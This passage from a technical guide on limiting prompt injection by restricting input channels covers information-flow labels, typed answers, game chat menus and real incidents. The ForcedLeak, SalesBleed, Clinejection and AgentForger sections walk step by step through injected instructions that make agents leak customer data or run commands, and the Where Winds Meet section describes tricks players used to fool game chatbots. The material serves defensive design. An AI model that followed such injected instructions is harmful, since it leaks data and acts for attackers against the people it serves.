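Capacity measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, regardless of what those outcomes are. One bit can approve a refund, whether the refund is £5 or £50,000, but an attacker who can write 951 bits into a log that no model or person reads has achieved nothing. In the ratings example, reducing 100 ratings to an average stops the seller from sending a sentence, but a five-star average is enough to get a bad product recommended.

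The designer therefore has to work out what the system will do when it receives each permitted value. For the refund field, this means checking who is entitled to a refund, which order a "yes" applies to, how much money it releases and whether the same person can send it again. A £50 limit enforced in ordinary code leaves the capacity at one bit but greatly reduces the possible loss.

### How FIDES handles a one-bit answer

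An agent that reads email has to make such decisions while it runs. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) made capacity part of the security rules for FIDES, an agent they built at Microsoft. They assume that the user is honest and that attacks arrive in data the agent retrieves.

FIDES gives every piece of data a trust label (T for trusted or U for untrusted) and a secrecy label (L for public or H for secret). When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so trusted secret data combined with untrusted public data is untrusted and secret. The secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both.

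Anything in a language model's context can affect its output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. Ordinary code then checks two policies before a tool runs. The first allows a consequential action, such as sending money, only if the request is trusted. The second allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Under these rules, reading one untrusted email would block most of the agent's later actions. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted results in opaque variables. The planner, the model that chooses actions, receives only a variable's name and can pass the contents to another tool without reading them. If it needs information from the contents, it can query a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. The planner specifies the type of answer, and the software restricts the tokens the quarantined model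 can produce to match that type.

Costa and colleagues order these types by capacity, with Boolean below enum and enum below string, and add the type to the label. A yes or no answer drawn from an untrusted public email gets the label ((U, L), bool). A policy may accept that label for a consequential action but reject ((U, L), string). With the Boolean, the untrusted email has influenced the decision by at most one bit.

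One example in the paper asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It fetches the emails into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and specifies a Boolean answer.
3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If it is "yes", the agent asks the quarantined model for the event details and stores them in a second variable.
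5. It creates the event from that variable, without the planner reading the details.

A policy that required wholly trusted input would block the last step, because the planner has read an answer based on untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy because a Boolean alone is "unlikely" to cause an injection. That is reasonable, although they don't test it. The one-bit limit covers only the planner's decision to create an event. An attacker who sends a fake meeting request can get the "yes" and supply the date, time and participants. In another of their examples, the agent books a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4, so an attacker who can write reviews only has to turn a "no" into a "yes" to trigger a booking.

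As described, the combined label also doesn't count repeated answers. Two combined values take the larger of their types, so two Booleans are still labelled Boolean. Ten yes-or-no answers in the planner's context would therefore have the same label as one, though together they can convey up to ten bits. A developer who wanted to limit the total would need a separate counter.

Accepting Boolean answers also affects robust declassification, a rule that Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic described in 2004. Under this rule, a system may release a secret on purpose, but an attacker must not be able to cause the release. FIDES has a policy of this form that lets some tools send data to someone not on the list of readers if the request itself is trusted. The user can then share a private file with an outsider, but an injected email can't make the agent do so. If the policy also treated a Boolean drawn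 from that email as trusted, the attacker could decide whether a release happened.

### What the AgentDojo tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after the team excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, so the advantage of FIDES lay in how many tasks it could still complete. The table gives the percentages with checks on and no attacks, for GPT-4o and for o1, a reasoning model:

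| Tasks | Ordinary agent, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Ordinary agent, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks with GPT-4o and 16 more with o1. Both models are old by late 2026, and a newer model would probably use the variables more reliably.

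The tested agent did not use typed answers because the team considered them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The absence of successful attacks was therefore due to the labels and policies, and the experiment can't show whether accepting a Boolean from untrusted data is safe.

It also can't show how many more tasks typed answers would make possible. They would help when the agent's next action depends on untrusted content, which is true of 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. But many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and one bit can't convey what the file says. Three other experiments, discussed below, examine typed handoffs between models more closely.

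### Endorsing a value from a short list

Endorsement means treating an answer derived from untrusted data as trusted. In FIDES, a policy can permit this whenever the answer's type has few enough possible values. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run can't then tell whether the system accepted a value as an intended exception or let a real leak through.

The LLMbda calculus, which first appeared in February 2026, is a small formal programming language for agents. Every value in it carries a label, and a program can make untrusted data trusted only with an explicit command, `endorse`, which a reviewer can search for. In the paper's email example, a model sorts an untrusted message into one of a fixed set of categories, and the program endorses the category. With n categories, the sender can influence what follows by at most log₂ n bits, so eight categories would allow at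 most three bits.

On its own, endorse accepts any value, so Garby and colleagues also describe a version that accepts only values on a short list. The program makes an endorsed copy of the value and compares it with the list. If the copy matches an entry, the program uses it. Otherwise, the program continues with the original, which is still labelled untrusted, and any tool that requires trusted data will reject it.

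Checking the original first wouldn't work, because the program would then be choosing its next step based on untrusted data. The calculus treats everything done after such a choice as untrusted, including the endorsement. The same rule would prevent code that an attacker inserted from endorsing anything, as long as the data the code came from still carried its untrusted label.

An earlier endorsement could remove that label, and the attacker's code could then make further endorsements with full effect. To prevent this, Garby and colleagues propose a second restricted version that marks each value it endorses and does not endorse a marked value again. This version doesn't limit how many separate values a program can endorse, so the developer still has to budget the bits.

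They have machine-checked proofs that endorsing a value never makes secret data public, but they leave a formal proof of the log₂ n limit to future work.

Tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks show why a short list can be too restrictive. An agent that could use endorsement completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never use, so a fairer figure is 2 of the remaining 423 runs. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Removing endorsement blocked this attack but also stopped the agent from doing legitimate tasks that depended on files.

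The agent mostly endorsed account numbers and amounts, which don't come from short lists, so these results don't test small-domain endorsement either. A bank could make the payee a low-cardinality field by letting the agent choose only from accounts the user has already saved. With twelve saved payees, the choice carries 3.6 bits, and the attacker can't add an account to the list. The attacker might still get the agent to pay the wrong payee, and the user would have to add new suppliers by hand before the agent could pay them.

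## What have games shown about menus, sentence builders and free text?

Designers of online worlds for children limited users to menus long before language models existed, because they couldn't filter free text reliably. Users often found ways around the menus.

In 1996, Disney was considering HercWorld, an online world based on its film *Hercules*. It consulted Electric Communities, whose founders had built some of the earliest social virtual worlds. In *The Untold History of Toontown’s SpeedChat* (Habitat Chronicles, 2007), co-founder Randy Farmer recounts that Disney's standard was that no child would be harassed, "even if they don't know they are being harassed". His team already knew that text filters couldn't guarantee this, and enough human moderators would have cost too much, so it advised Disney to leave out chat.

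### Safe words and unsafe sentences

Someone from Disney suggested letting children build sentences from a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager replied that KA-Worlds, an earlier project to connect children in hospitals, had already tried this. Its developers had spent several weeks building drop-down menus of basic grammar and harmless nouns, such as cars and animals. When they had a 14-year-old boy try the menus, within minutes he had written, "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny." The developers gave up on the sentence builder.

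Farmer heard this anecdote about one boy in a meeting and published it about eleven years later. Even so, a single counterexample is enough to refute the developers' belief that their vocabulary could produce only harmless sentences.

They had reviewed the individual words but not the sentences that other children would read. Suppose a builder has six menus of 50 words each. A reviewer can read all 300 words in a few minutes, but they can form 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, sentences. The reviewer has to imagine every bad meaning someone could express, while a teenager only has to think of one and pick the words closest to it.

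Deleting "bunny" wouldn't have helped much, because the innuendo depends mainly on "stick" and "up", and other nouns would have worked too. The developers could have limited the nouns allowed after "stick", but with enough rules like this, they would in effect have been writing the sentences themselves.

Electric Communities, by then renamed, later built a simple graphical chat for Zoog Disney, a block of television programmes for pre-teens. Children chose from dozens of complete sentences written in advance, so a reviewer could read everything that a child could send in one message. Disney ran the chat for about six months, and Farmer doubts that it was ever very popular.

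The idea returned in 2002 as SpeedChat, in Disney's online game Toontown. A player chose a subject and then a sentence from a submenu. The game completed some sentences, such as "I need to find …", with items that the player's current quests required. This made the menu more useful without letting players compose anything. If a game has 200 quest items, that template produces 200 sentences, few enough for a person to read them all.

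### How players passed secret codes with furniture

Toontown also allowed free chat between players who had exchanged a secret code, which the game generated with a parent's permission. Disney expected children to print their codes and hand them to friends on the playground. It relied on SpeedChat to stop strangers from exchanging codes inside the game.

Soon after launch, Toontown gave players houses with furniture that they could move around and show to visitors. Habitat Chronicles describes how players used it to pass codes:

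1. The host asks a stranger to be friends and invites them to the house, using SpeedChat sentences.
2. The host arranges the furniture or picture frames into the first character of the code and says "Okay".
3. The guest writes the character on a piece of paper and replies "Okay".
4. They repeat this for each character, and the host removes the objects to indicate a space.
5. The guest enters the finished code, and the two can then write to each other freely.

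Schneier's *Ubiquity of Communication* (2007) quotes instructions that players published for one another, with "4yt 56s" as a sample code. According to the instructions, players with many picture frames in their houses are usually looking for secret friends, so the frames also helped strangers find each other.

An eight-character code made of letters and digits has 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values, which is about 41 bits. A stranger has almost no chance of guessing it, but a willing host can pass it on with eight arrangements of furniture and sixteen "Okays". If each arrangement takes a minute, the exchange takes eight minutes. The code then opens a channel that carries any amount of free text.

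Farmer had warned Disney about this in the HercWorld meeting, when a designer proposed letting children push Roman columns and blocks around. He said, "If you can put down objects, you've got chat," and predicted that players would use the columns and blocks to spell out swear words and phone numbers.

Removing the furniture wouldn't have solved the problem. Schneier notes that players also had protocols based on gestures and on SpeedChat's own sentences. Two players can assign a letter or digit to each of 36 harmless sentences and send the code in eight messages. They need to share a table that matches sentences to characters, whereas anyone can recognise a 4 made of picture frames. Disney could have made the code less useful to strangers by also requiring a parent to approve each new friend by name.

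### What changes when the receiver is a model

In Toontown, the person receiving the message wanted it and helped the sender get around Disney's rules. A model normally has no agreement to help an attacker this way.

The guest also kept notes on paper, which Disney couldn't erase. A model that processes one arrangement per call has the whole message only if the application resends the conversation history.

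The risk also depends on how the software describes the furniture to the model. If it reports only "three chairs and a bed", the arrangement is lost. A list of coordinates preserves the arrangement, but the model would have to work out what it looks like. A screenshot is riskier because many models accept images and can read writing in them. Suppose a decorating game asks such a model to comment on players' rooms, and each room is a 10 × 10 grid whose squares can be empty or occupied. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, so a room can carry 100 bits, and a player can use the furniture to spell short words that the model can read without a secret table.

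The failure of the sentence builder applies more directly to language models. A model processes the whole sentence, so a menu of individually harmless words can produce an instruction just as it can produce an innuendo. The attacker needs no accomplice, because the model has already learned English. The developer of an email agent should worry more about "send", "all" and "files" than about "stick", which Disney had to worry about.

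### Infinite Craft's expanding menu

In Infinite Craft, a browser game that Neal Agarwal released in January 2024, players combine tiles instead of writing to the language model. They start with fire, water, earth and wind, and drag one tile onto another to make something new. Earth and water, for example, make a plant. Agarwal explained in PC Gamer's *This browser-based 'endless crafting game' starts you off with fire and water* that when someone tries a new combination, Meta's Llama 2 generates the result. The game saves that result, so anyone who later combines the same two tiles gets it without another model call.

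The results become tiles that players can combine again, so the menu keeps growing. The table shows how quickly this could happen if a player tried every pair in each round, including each tile with itself, and every pair produced a different new tile:

| Round | Tiles available | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 105 |
| 3 | 109 | 5,995 |
| 4 | 5,999 | 17,997,000 |

The real menu grows more slowly because different pairs often produce the same tile. Even so, the developer chose only the first four names. The model writes the rest in response to players' choices, so the menu isn't an enum in the sense used so far, and nobody can review all its values in advance.

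Players can also influence which names the model produces, though not very reliably. One of PC Gamer's editors made Yoda by combining the Tao with a Yeti, then combined Yoda with Yin and Yang to get "Yin-Yoda". The reporter tried to make the Tao as well, but got Genius, the Universe, the Big Bang and God instead.

A patient player might be able to reach a tile whose name reads as an instruction, though there seems to be no published test of this. In Infinite Craft, the result would probably be another strange tile, because the model only names things. The same design would be more dangerous in an agent that can send emails, because the tile's name would enter the prompt as unreviewed text. FIDES, the agent with trust labels, would correctly mark any name the model produced from an outsider's choices as untrusted.

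Saving the results doesn't make them safe either. In the finance example, a person approved each stored answer before any user received it. Infinite Craft filters offensive results, but the model's answer otherwise enters the game without review. If a bad result gets through, every later player who tries that pair gets it until someone corrects the entry.

A developer could limit the menu to a fixed list of 1,000 names and make the model choose each result from it. The developer could then generate the results for all 500,500 possible pairs before release. Older games such as Doodle God already used set combinations. But players would lose the surprise that makes Infinite Craft appealing, since they could no longer discover something like "Rice Krispie Trees" unless it was already on the list.

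As with any menu, the server has to enforce the restriction to tiles. Hacklines' *Infinite Craft* points out that anyone can write a short Python program that sends pairs directly to the game's server, so the server has to check that both items are tiles the game has already made.

### What players could do with free text

Where Winds Meet is a martial-arts role-playing game set in medieval China. Everstone Studio launched it worldwide on 14 November 2025, the date announced in PlayStation Blog's *Where Winds Meet*. Some of its minor characters appear to run on language models, and players can talk to them by typing or speaking into a microphone, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. About 190,000 people were playing on Steam at the time of the report.

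Players have a reason to manipulate these characters. Befriended characters send rewards at irregular intervals, according to MeinMMO's *How to Make Friends with Chai Bakun in Where Winds Meet*. A character may ask for help with a task, such as hiding some treasure, and becomes friendly once the player has done it. The guide includes messages for players to copy into the chat.

PCGamesN describes two ways that players got the rewards without doing the tasks. The first was to repeat the end of whatever the character said as a question. A player asked to find the buried treasure chest would reply "The buried treasure chest?" and continue like this until the character thanked them and ended the conversation.

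The second method copied the way the characters use brackets in their own messages to describe what they are doing. Players wrote in brackets that they had completed the task, and the characters accepted it. GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* calls this the more effective of the two methods.

The bracket trick works because players can type the same brackets that the conversation uses to distinguish actions from speech. Separators fail to protect a prompt for the same reason. An ordinary quest menu might offer "Hand over the chest", and the game's code would show that option only if the player had the chest. Removing free text would stop players from inventing actions, but it is the check on their belongings that would stop them from claiming a reward they hadn't earned. A menu that offered "I've done it" without a check would be as easy to cheat as the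 chat.

Other players tried to make the characters say absurd things. One player convinced a character called Zhao Dali that he was the father of the player's child. The player then demanded child support and later told him that the child had died. Another player asked him what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. He suggested deep-frying the potatoes, but admitted that ketchup didn't exist in China during the Song dynasty.

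These accounts come from players' posts reported by the gaming press. They show that the tricks sometimes worked, but nobody counted the failed attempts, so the attack success rate is unknown. The stakes were also low. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* notes that the chat characters don't replace the major ones or affect the game's lore. It may be reasonable for a developer in this position to accept a few undeserved gifts so that players can talk to characters freely. De Meo, in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature*, values the characters for how they respond to unexpected behaviour, and describes one that retaliated after a player taunted it repeatedly.

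The same game also has "Gift of Gab" debates, a much more restricted form of conversation in which players draw a set of dialogue cards and play one each turn. Deltia's Gaming explains in *Where Winds Meet* that a light card might use one or two inspiration points, while a heavy one uses three or four and takes more of the opponent's health. A player can't win by typing "(wins the debate)", because the debates have no text input and the rules calculate the damage. Everstone probably chose cards to create a balanced contest, but the cards also keep the player's own words from affecting the result.

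Free text costs more to manage when other players see what it produces. In Bobium Brawlers, a 2026 iPhone game from Studio Atelico, players describe a creature in writing, and the game generates a battle card with a picture, abilities and statistics. Creative Bloq's *I experienced an AI-first game in action* reports that the studio reviews creatures internally, applies strict style filters and lets players flag problems. Farmer's team had advised Disney against chat because of the cost of this kind of moderation.

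### Hidden Door's cards and rewritten choices

Clear examples of recent language-model games that accept only cards or menu choices for security reasons are hard to find. Hidden Door, a storytelling platform that opened to the public in August 2025, comes fairly close. Players create a character in a fictional world such as that of *Pride and Prejudice* and direct the story with cards and suggested actions. They choose the character's basic concept, such as "gossip columnist", from thousands of options. Chief executive Hilary Mason said in GamesBeat's *Hidden Door launches social role-playing platform with AI* that players can't type the concept in plain text.

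The company chose this design partly for safety and partly for ease of use. Mason said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Taking a peek behind Hidden Door's AI* that cards "constrain the possibility space", and that owners of fictional worlds want to be confident that the game will respect their rules. The company's tests had also found an open text box to be a "terrible" experience. Players had writer's block or couldn't spell what they wanted, Mason said in PC Gamer's *I saw the first major 'AI game' coming to PC*.

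The released game still lets players type an action, but it doesn't carry the action out immediately. Bicking (2025), in *Hidden Door design review*, found that the game used his text to generate a new set of choices. When he typed that he would pull out a sword and slay the driver, one of the choices was exactly that. When he tried to summon an ancient demon, the game offered the choice of calling on "a mythical creature" instead. It did not let him punch through a beast's chest and remove its heart, but later allowed him to jam a compass down another character's throat.

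Bicking calls it trivial to "prompt-hack" the story, but notes that players affect only their own. His test shows why the final menu makes the input look more restricted than it is. Picking one of three actions conveys at most 1.6 bits, but the actions may contain what the player has just typed, after it has passed through a filter. The size of the menu therefore no longer limits what the player can tell the model.

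In GamesBeat's *How to turn AI into an agent of creativity* (2026), Mason says that players' text goes into a game-engine layer, which is a database, instead of straight into a model and out again. How much this restricts players depends on what the database fields can hold. A field limited to ten permitted actions would remove the player's wording, whereas a free-text description field could preserve it.

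Hidden Door also restricts the story. Its staff write the plots by hand, and the model turns them into prose using the player's choices. Isobel (2026), in *Is AI gaming ready for primetime?*, found the result rigid compared with fan fiction, with a new set of choices after every two paragraphs. One story, about restarting a broken Wi-Fi network, ended when she reached the server room, before she had fixed anything. Bicking found many of the choices boring too, but he blames the writing and the lack of a consistent world behind it, and argues that free text wouldn't fix a dull passage. Their reviews therefore don't show how much of the disappointment came from the menus.

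An earlier version of Hidden Door had players type a word to search through a list of generated actions. A search box can keep the player's text away from the model if ordinary code uses the word to search an existing list, then discards it and sends the model only the selected entry. If the software asks a model to write new entries based on the word, the player's text reaches the model. The two designs can look identical on screen, so the developer has to trace where the typed word goes.

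## How does free text get back in through forms and APIs?

Most fields on a business form could be menus, dates or short numbers, but one text box is enough to let an attacker write to the model. In September 2025, the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The attack used the description box on a contact form.

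### ForcedLeak

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its public website and saves each visitor's entry as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's report, which compares five of the form's fields as places to put instructions. Noma judged four of them too short, because the first name and company fields hold 40 characters each and the last name and email fields hold 80 each. It chose the description field, which holds up to 42,000.

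With a 27-symbol alphabet, the description field can carry about 200,000 bits. The other fields are much smaller, but even a 40-character first name can carry 190 bits. Noma wanted room for several steps of instructions, but an attacker with a simpler goal might need only one line. An agent that reads the whole record also sees the four shorter fields together, which hold 240 characters in total.

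Noma's attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description, and Salesforce stores them.
2. An employee later asks Agentforce to check that lead, answer its questions and draft an email with the results.
3. The agent retrieves the record, which puts the description in its context alongside the employee's request.
4. The agent follows the attacker's instructions and looks up the email addresses of other leads.
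5. It adds an image to its reply, with those addresses inside the image's web address. Loading the image sends them to the attacker's server.

Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, which should have blocked the last step. However, one of those domains had expired, and buying it cost $5.

The test exposed leads' email addresses. Noma says a real attack could also have reached sales plans, internal communications and years of customer history. Noma ran the attack itself and doesn't report any customer losing data this way. The employee's request made the attack easier, because it told the agent to answer whatever the lead had asked. Noma reasonably calls this a normal business request, but the test doesn't show how often the attack would work if an employee asked only for the lead's phone number.

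The design error was letting text from a field that anyone on the internet could fill in reach an agent that could search the customer database. Salesforce's fix left that route open. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Salesforce also took back the expired domain. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the company said the address check protects against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", so it expected some injections to still succeed.

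Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that in August 2025 it had also begun requiring a person to confirm more Agentforce actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Those confirmations wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, which took the data out through an image.

### The same form, two more times

In April 2026, researchers again used a public lead form to inject instructions into Agentforce. This time, the agent emailed the lead data out, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). A Microsoft SharePoint form allowed a similar attack on Copilot. Claw Times, relaying a VentureBeat report, says Salesforce "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default when an agent sends email.

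The security company Zenity then disclosed SalesBleed on 24 September 2026. It also started with a Web-to-Lead form, but got around the check on web addresses by leaking data through DNS, the system computers use to look up domain names. If an agent's output triggers a lookup for a name that contains customer data, whoever runs that domain's name server can read the data, even if no page or image loads. Salesforce had completed its fix on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

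Limiting where an agent can send data is still worthwhile, because it also protects against injections from emails and documents. But the defender has to find every route by which data can leave, and in about a year researchers had used images, email and DNS. None of the three attacks would have worked through this form if the description had never reached the agent.

Noma recommends strict input validation and injection detection for every field that outsiders control. Validation works for a menu, but a customer's description of what they want can't be checked against a list of allowed answers. Nasr and colleagues found weaknesses in detectors when they tested them against adaptive attacks. A company could instead give the agent only the typed fields, such as the product of interest and the size of the customer's business, and leave the description for a salesperson to read.

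Free text can also get back in through existing records. Text that someone submitted last year can stay in a database until an employee asks an agent about it, so replacing the description box with menus today wouldn't make the old leads safe.

### An issue title as a command

The text doesn't have to be long to carry an attack. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool, added an agent to triage the bug reports and feature requests that users submit as GitHub issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan found in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could attack this agent until 9 February 2026.

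Whenever someone opened an issue, the software inserted the issue's title into the agent's prompt and ran the agent. The agent could run shell commands and read and write files (Willison, 2026), so an attacker could write a title that made the agent run a command on Cline's build system.

The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry, dated 17 February 2026, says an unknown actor reportedly used the injection, along with a weakness in how the build system stored files between jobs, to obtain the credentials for publishing Cline. The attacker then released an unauthorised version of its command-line package. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a security vendor's blog post, says this version stayed available for about eight hours and installed a second AI agent on users' computers. The post's figure of about 4,000 refers to downloads, not confirmed infections.

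Sorting issues didn't require such broad powers. A model without tools could have read each issue and returned "bug", "feature request", "question" or "duplicate", and ordinary code could have added that label. An attacker might still get an issue mislabelled, but couldn't use the label to run a command. An experiment with a bug-fixing agent, discussed below, tests a similar separation.

### Text boxes next to the menus

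A question with eight options and an "Other, please specify" box accepts any text that fits in the box. Reviewers can easily miss this because the field looks like a menu. Many forms also store the selected option and the typed answer in the same database column, so later code can't distinguish the developer's words from the user's.

The developer can fix this by making "other" a ninth option and storing the typed answer separately for a person to read. The model then receives only "other", meaning that none of the eight options applied. If forty people type "feather allergy", the developer can add it to the menu.

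Names can't come from a menu, and restricting their characters doesn't help much. A rule that permits only letters, spaces, hyphens and apostrophes accepts "Siobhán O'Brien", but also "Please Approve My Refund". A stricter rule would soon reject real names. The model usually doesn't need the name. It can write "Dear [guest]", and ordinary code can insert the name afterwards, as in a mail merge. This works as long as no later model call reads the finished letter.

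An email address can carry a short sentence with dots between the words, because the part before the @ can hold up to 64 characters. Software can store the address and send the message without showing the address to the model. For a postal address, the user can pick theirs from the postal service's list, and the software can give the model only the delivery zone.

An uploaded file brings in text through both its contents and its name. A developer may keep the contents from an agent but still show it a list of file names to choose from. The server can instead give each upload a number and show the original name only to people.

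APIs can also accept free text, even when every request is valid JSON. In JSON Schema, a common format for declaring what a request may contain, a string accepts any text unless the developer adds a restriction such as an enum. An object accepts undeclared fields unless the developer forbids them, and a list has no maximum length by default. Some validators ignore a declared format such as "email" unless the developer turns that check on.

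A short script can search a schema for all of these gaps. The developer can then decide whether to restrict each field or keep it out of the prompt. A script that checks only for string fields would miss an object that accepts undeclared fields, because an attacker can write a sentence as the name of a new field.

The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) describes free text getting in through a web link. OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, accepted settings through the link that opened it. One setting named a template and could have been an enum, but another contained a free-text prompt, which the builder submitted as soon as the page loaded.

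Zenity showed that an attacker could send an employee such a link and have the builder create an agent in the employee's account. The prompt contained instructions to connect the agent to the employee's existing apps, turn off approvals and run it every hour. The agent would then check for emails from the attacker, carry out the tasks in them and send back the results. The attack took only one click from the employee, who had to be logged in, have access to the feature and have already connected at least one app.

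OpenAI fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026. If the prompt had been removed from the link, an attacker could have chosen only a template. A milder change would have been to fill in the text box without submitting it, though a hurried employee might still have pressed "send". Neither change would make it safe for a link to create an agent by itself, so the builder should also ask the user to confirm before creating an agent or giving it access to an app.

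### Menus that only the browser enforces

A dropdown on a web page doesn't limit what an attacker can send to the server. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists relying on such browser-side limits as CWE-602, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security". The remedy is to check the value again on the server.

Developers can miss an entry point. A hotel's website may check the room type while an older version of its phone app sends bookings to a different address on the server. Travel agents may upload bookings in a spreadsheet, and call-centre staff may have their own form. If each route has its own validation code, one can easily lack a check.

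Putting the check in the function that builds the prompt is safer, because every route has to use that function. An automated test can then send an invalid room type through each route and confirm that the model never receives it.

### Lists that somebody else wrote

Free text can get back in through menu labels that other users wrote. Suppose a project-management assistant lets an employee pick one of twelve projects to summarise. The browser sends only the number 7, and the server checks it, but the software then looks up the name of project 7 and puts it in the prompt. If a contractor named that project, the contractor has written part of the prompt, even though the employee's choice can carry only about 3.6 bits.

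The developer can send the model the project's number, or a category from a fixed list, and let ordinary code display the name. If the model needs the names, someone can review them first. The review has to cover later edits too, because a contractor could get a harmless name approved and then change it.

Some APIs let the caller supply the entire schema. The software can guarantee that the model's answer is one of the values the schema allows, but the caller wrote those values and possibly a description of each. Many systems put these descriptions in the prompt to help the model choose, which lets the caller add free text to the prompt. For a public service, the operator can store a few approved schemas and let callers choose one by number.

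Free text can also reach an agent through tool descriptions. An agent typically reads a description of each available tool to decide when to use it. An outside company that provides a currency converter can put instructions in the converter's description, and the agent will read them even if the user never asks for a conversion. The operator can review the description, save a copy and refuse to load a changed version until someone has approved it.

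### Documents fetched after a typed request

ForcedLeak would have been possible even if employees couldn't type anything to Agentforce. Suppose Salesforce had given them only a button labelled "Answer this lead's questions". Pressing it on lead 1,042 would send one approved command and one number, but the agent would still fetch the description the attacker wrote.

The menu-based travel assistant has the same weakness when it retrieves hotel descriptions. A developer who checks only the traveller's request will miss this text because it arrives after the request.

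A hotel search can give the model typed facts, such as the price, star rating and distance from the station, instead of the hotel's description. The web page can still show the description to the traveller without sending it to the model. The model can't answer a question like "Which hotel sounds the most romantic?" from those facts, so a developer who wants to support such questions needs another way to handle the text.

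### Auditing a hotel-booking form

Suppose a website takes bookings for 120 independent hotels. After a guest completes the form, a model suggests extras and drafts a confirmation message. The developer has used menus where they seemed natural and puts most of the booking record in the prompt. The audit lists every field, including a hidden one and some text that the guest never sees as part of the form:

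| Field | Current type | Domain size | Reaches the model? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Enum | 120 | Yes, as the hotel's name | Approve each name and any later change |
| Arrival date | Date | 365 in the calendar, but the server accepts any string | Yes | Check the type and range on the server |
| Nights | Whole number from 1 to 14 | 14 | Yes | Keep |
| Guests | 1 to 4 adults and 0 to 3 children | 16 | Yes | Check that the room can hold them |
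| Room type | Menu with labels written by hotels | Up to 10 choices, but the labels can contain any text | Yes, as the label | Assign each room to one of 5 categories defined by the website |
| Reason for stay | 4 options and a 100-character "Other" box | About 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ | Yes | Make "other" a fifth option and remove the box |
| Guest's name | String of up to 80 characters | About 2 × 10¹⁵⁸ | Yes | Insert it after the model has finished |
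| Email | String | Any email address | No | Keep it out of the prompt |
| Discount code | 8 letters or digits | About 2.8 trillion | Yes | Look it up and pass on one of 4 discount levels |
| Passport scan | File | Any file with any name | File name only | Replace the name with a number and keep both from the model |
| Price | Hidden number sent by the browser | Any number | Yes | Ignore it and calculate the price on the server |
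| Special requests | String of up to 1,000 characters | About 5 × 10¹⁹⁷⁷ | Yes | Offer 12 tick boxes and a separate note for staff |
| Cancellation terms | Text fetched from the hotel | Any text | Yes | Store the deadline as 0 to 30 days and the refund as 0%, 50% or 100% |

The price field is dangerous even though it is numeric, because a guest can edit the number in the browser and request a £400 room for £1. Removing free text from the rest of the form wouldn't prevent this. Tenable's researchers got a similar result by persuading an agent built in Microsoft Copilot Studio to allow a free holiday booking. If ordinary code calculates the price and takes the payment, neither the browser nor the model can change the price.

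The server also has to check who may use a discount code and limit the number of guesses, because a type check doesn't stop a guest from getting a discount with a valid code meant for someone else. The model receives only the discount level, not the code.

Before these changes, the special-requests box alone could carry about 6,570 bits. Afterwards, the guest can send the model one of about 4 trillion combinations of values, or 42 bits. The 12 tick boxes account for 12 of those bits because a guest can tick any combination of them.

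That is far too many combinations for a person to read, but apart from numbers and dates, they contain only 146 different phrases: 120 hotel names, 5 room categories, 5 reasons for staying, 4 discount levels and 12 special needs. Each phrase has a fixed place in the prompt, so a guest can't rearrange the phrases into a new sentence as they could with a sentence builder. The developer should still test combinations that seem likely to cause trouble, such as the largest discount with the most expensive hotel.

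The remaining risk is the note for staff. A receptionist might ask the hotel's own assistant to "check tomorrow's bookings and deal with any requests", and the assistant might read the note. ForcedLeak used the same route, but with a salesperson instead of a receptionist. The developer therefore has to keep the note out of every record that an agent with tools can retrieve, including bookings made before the change.

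## Can a second model turn free text into safe typed values?

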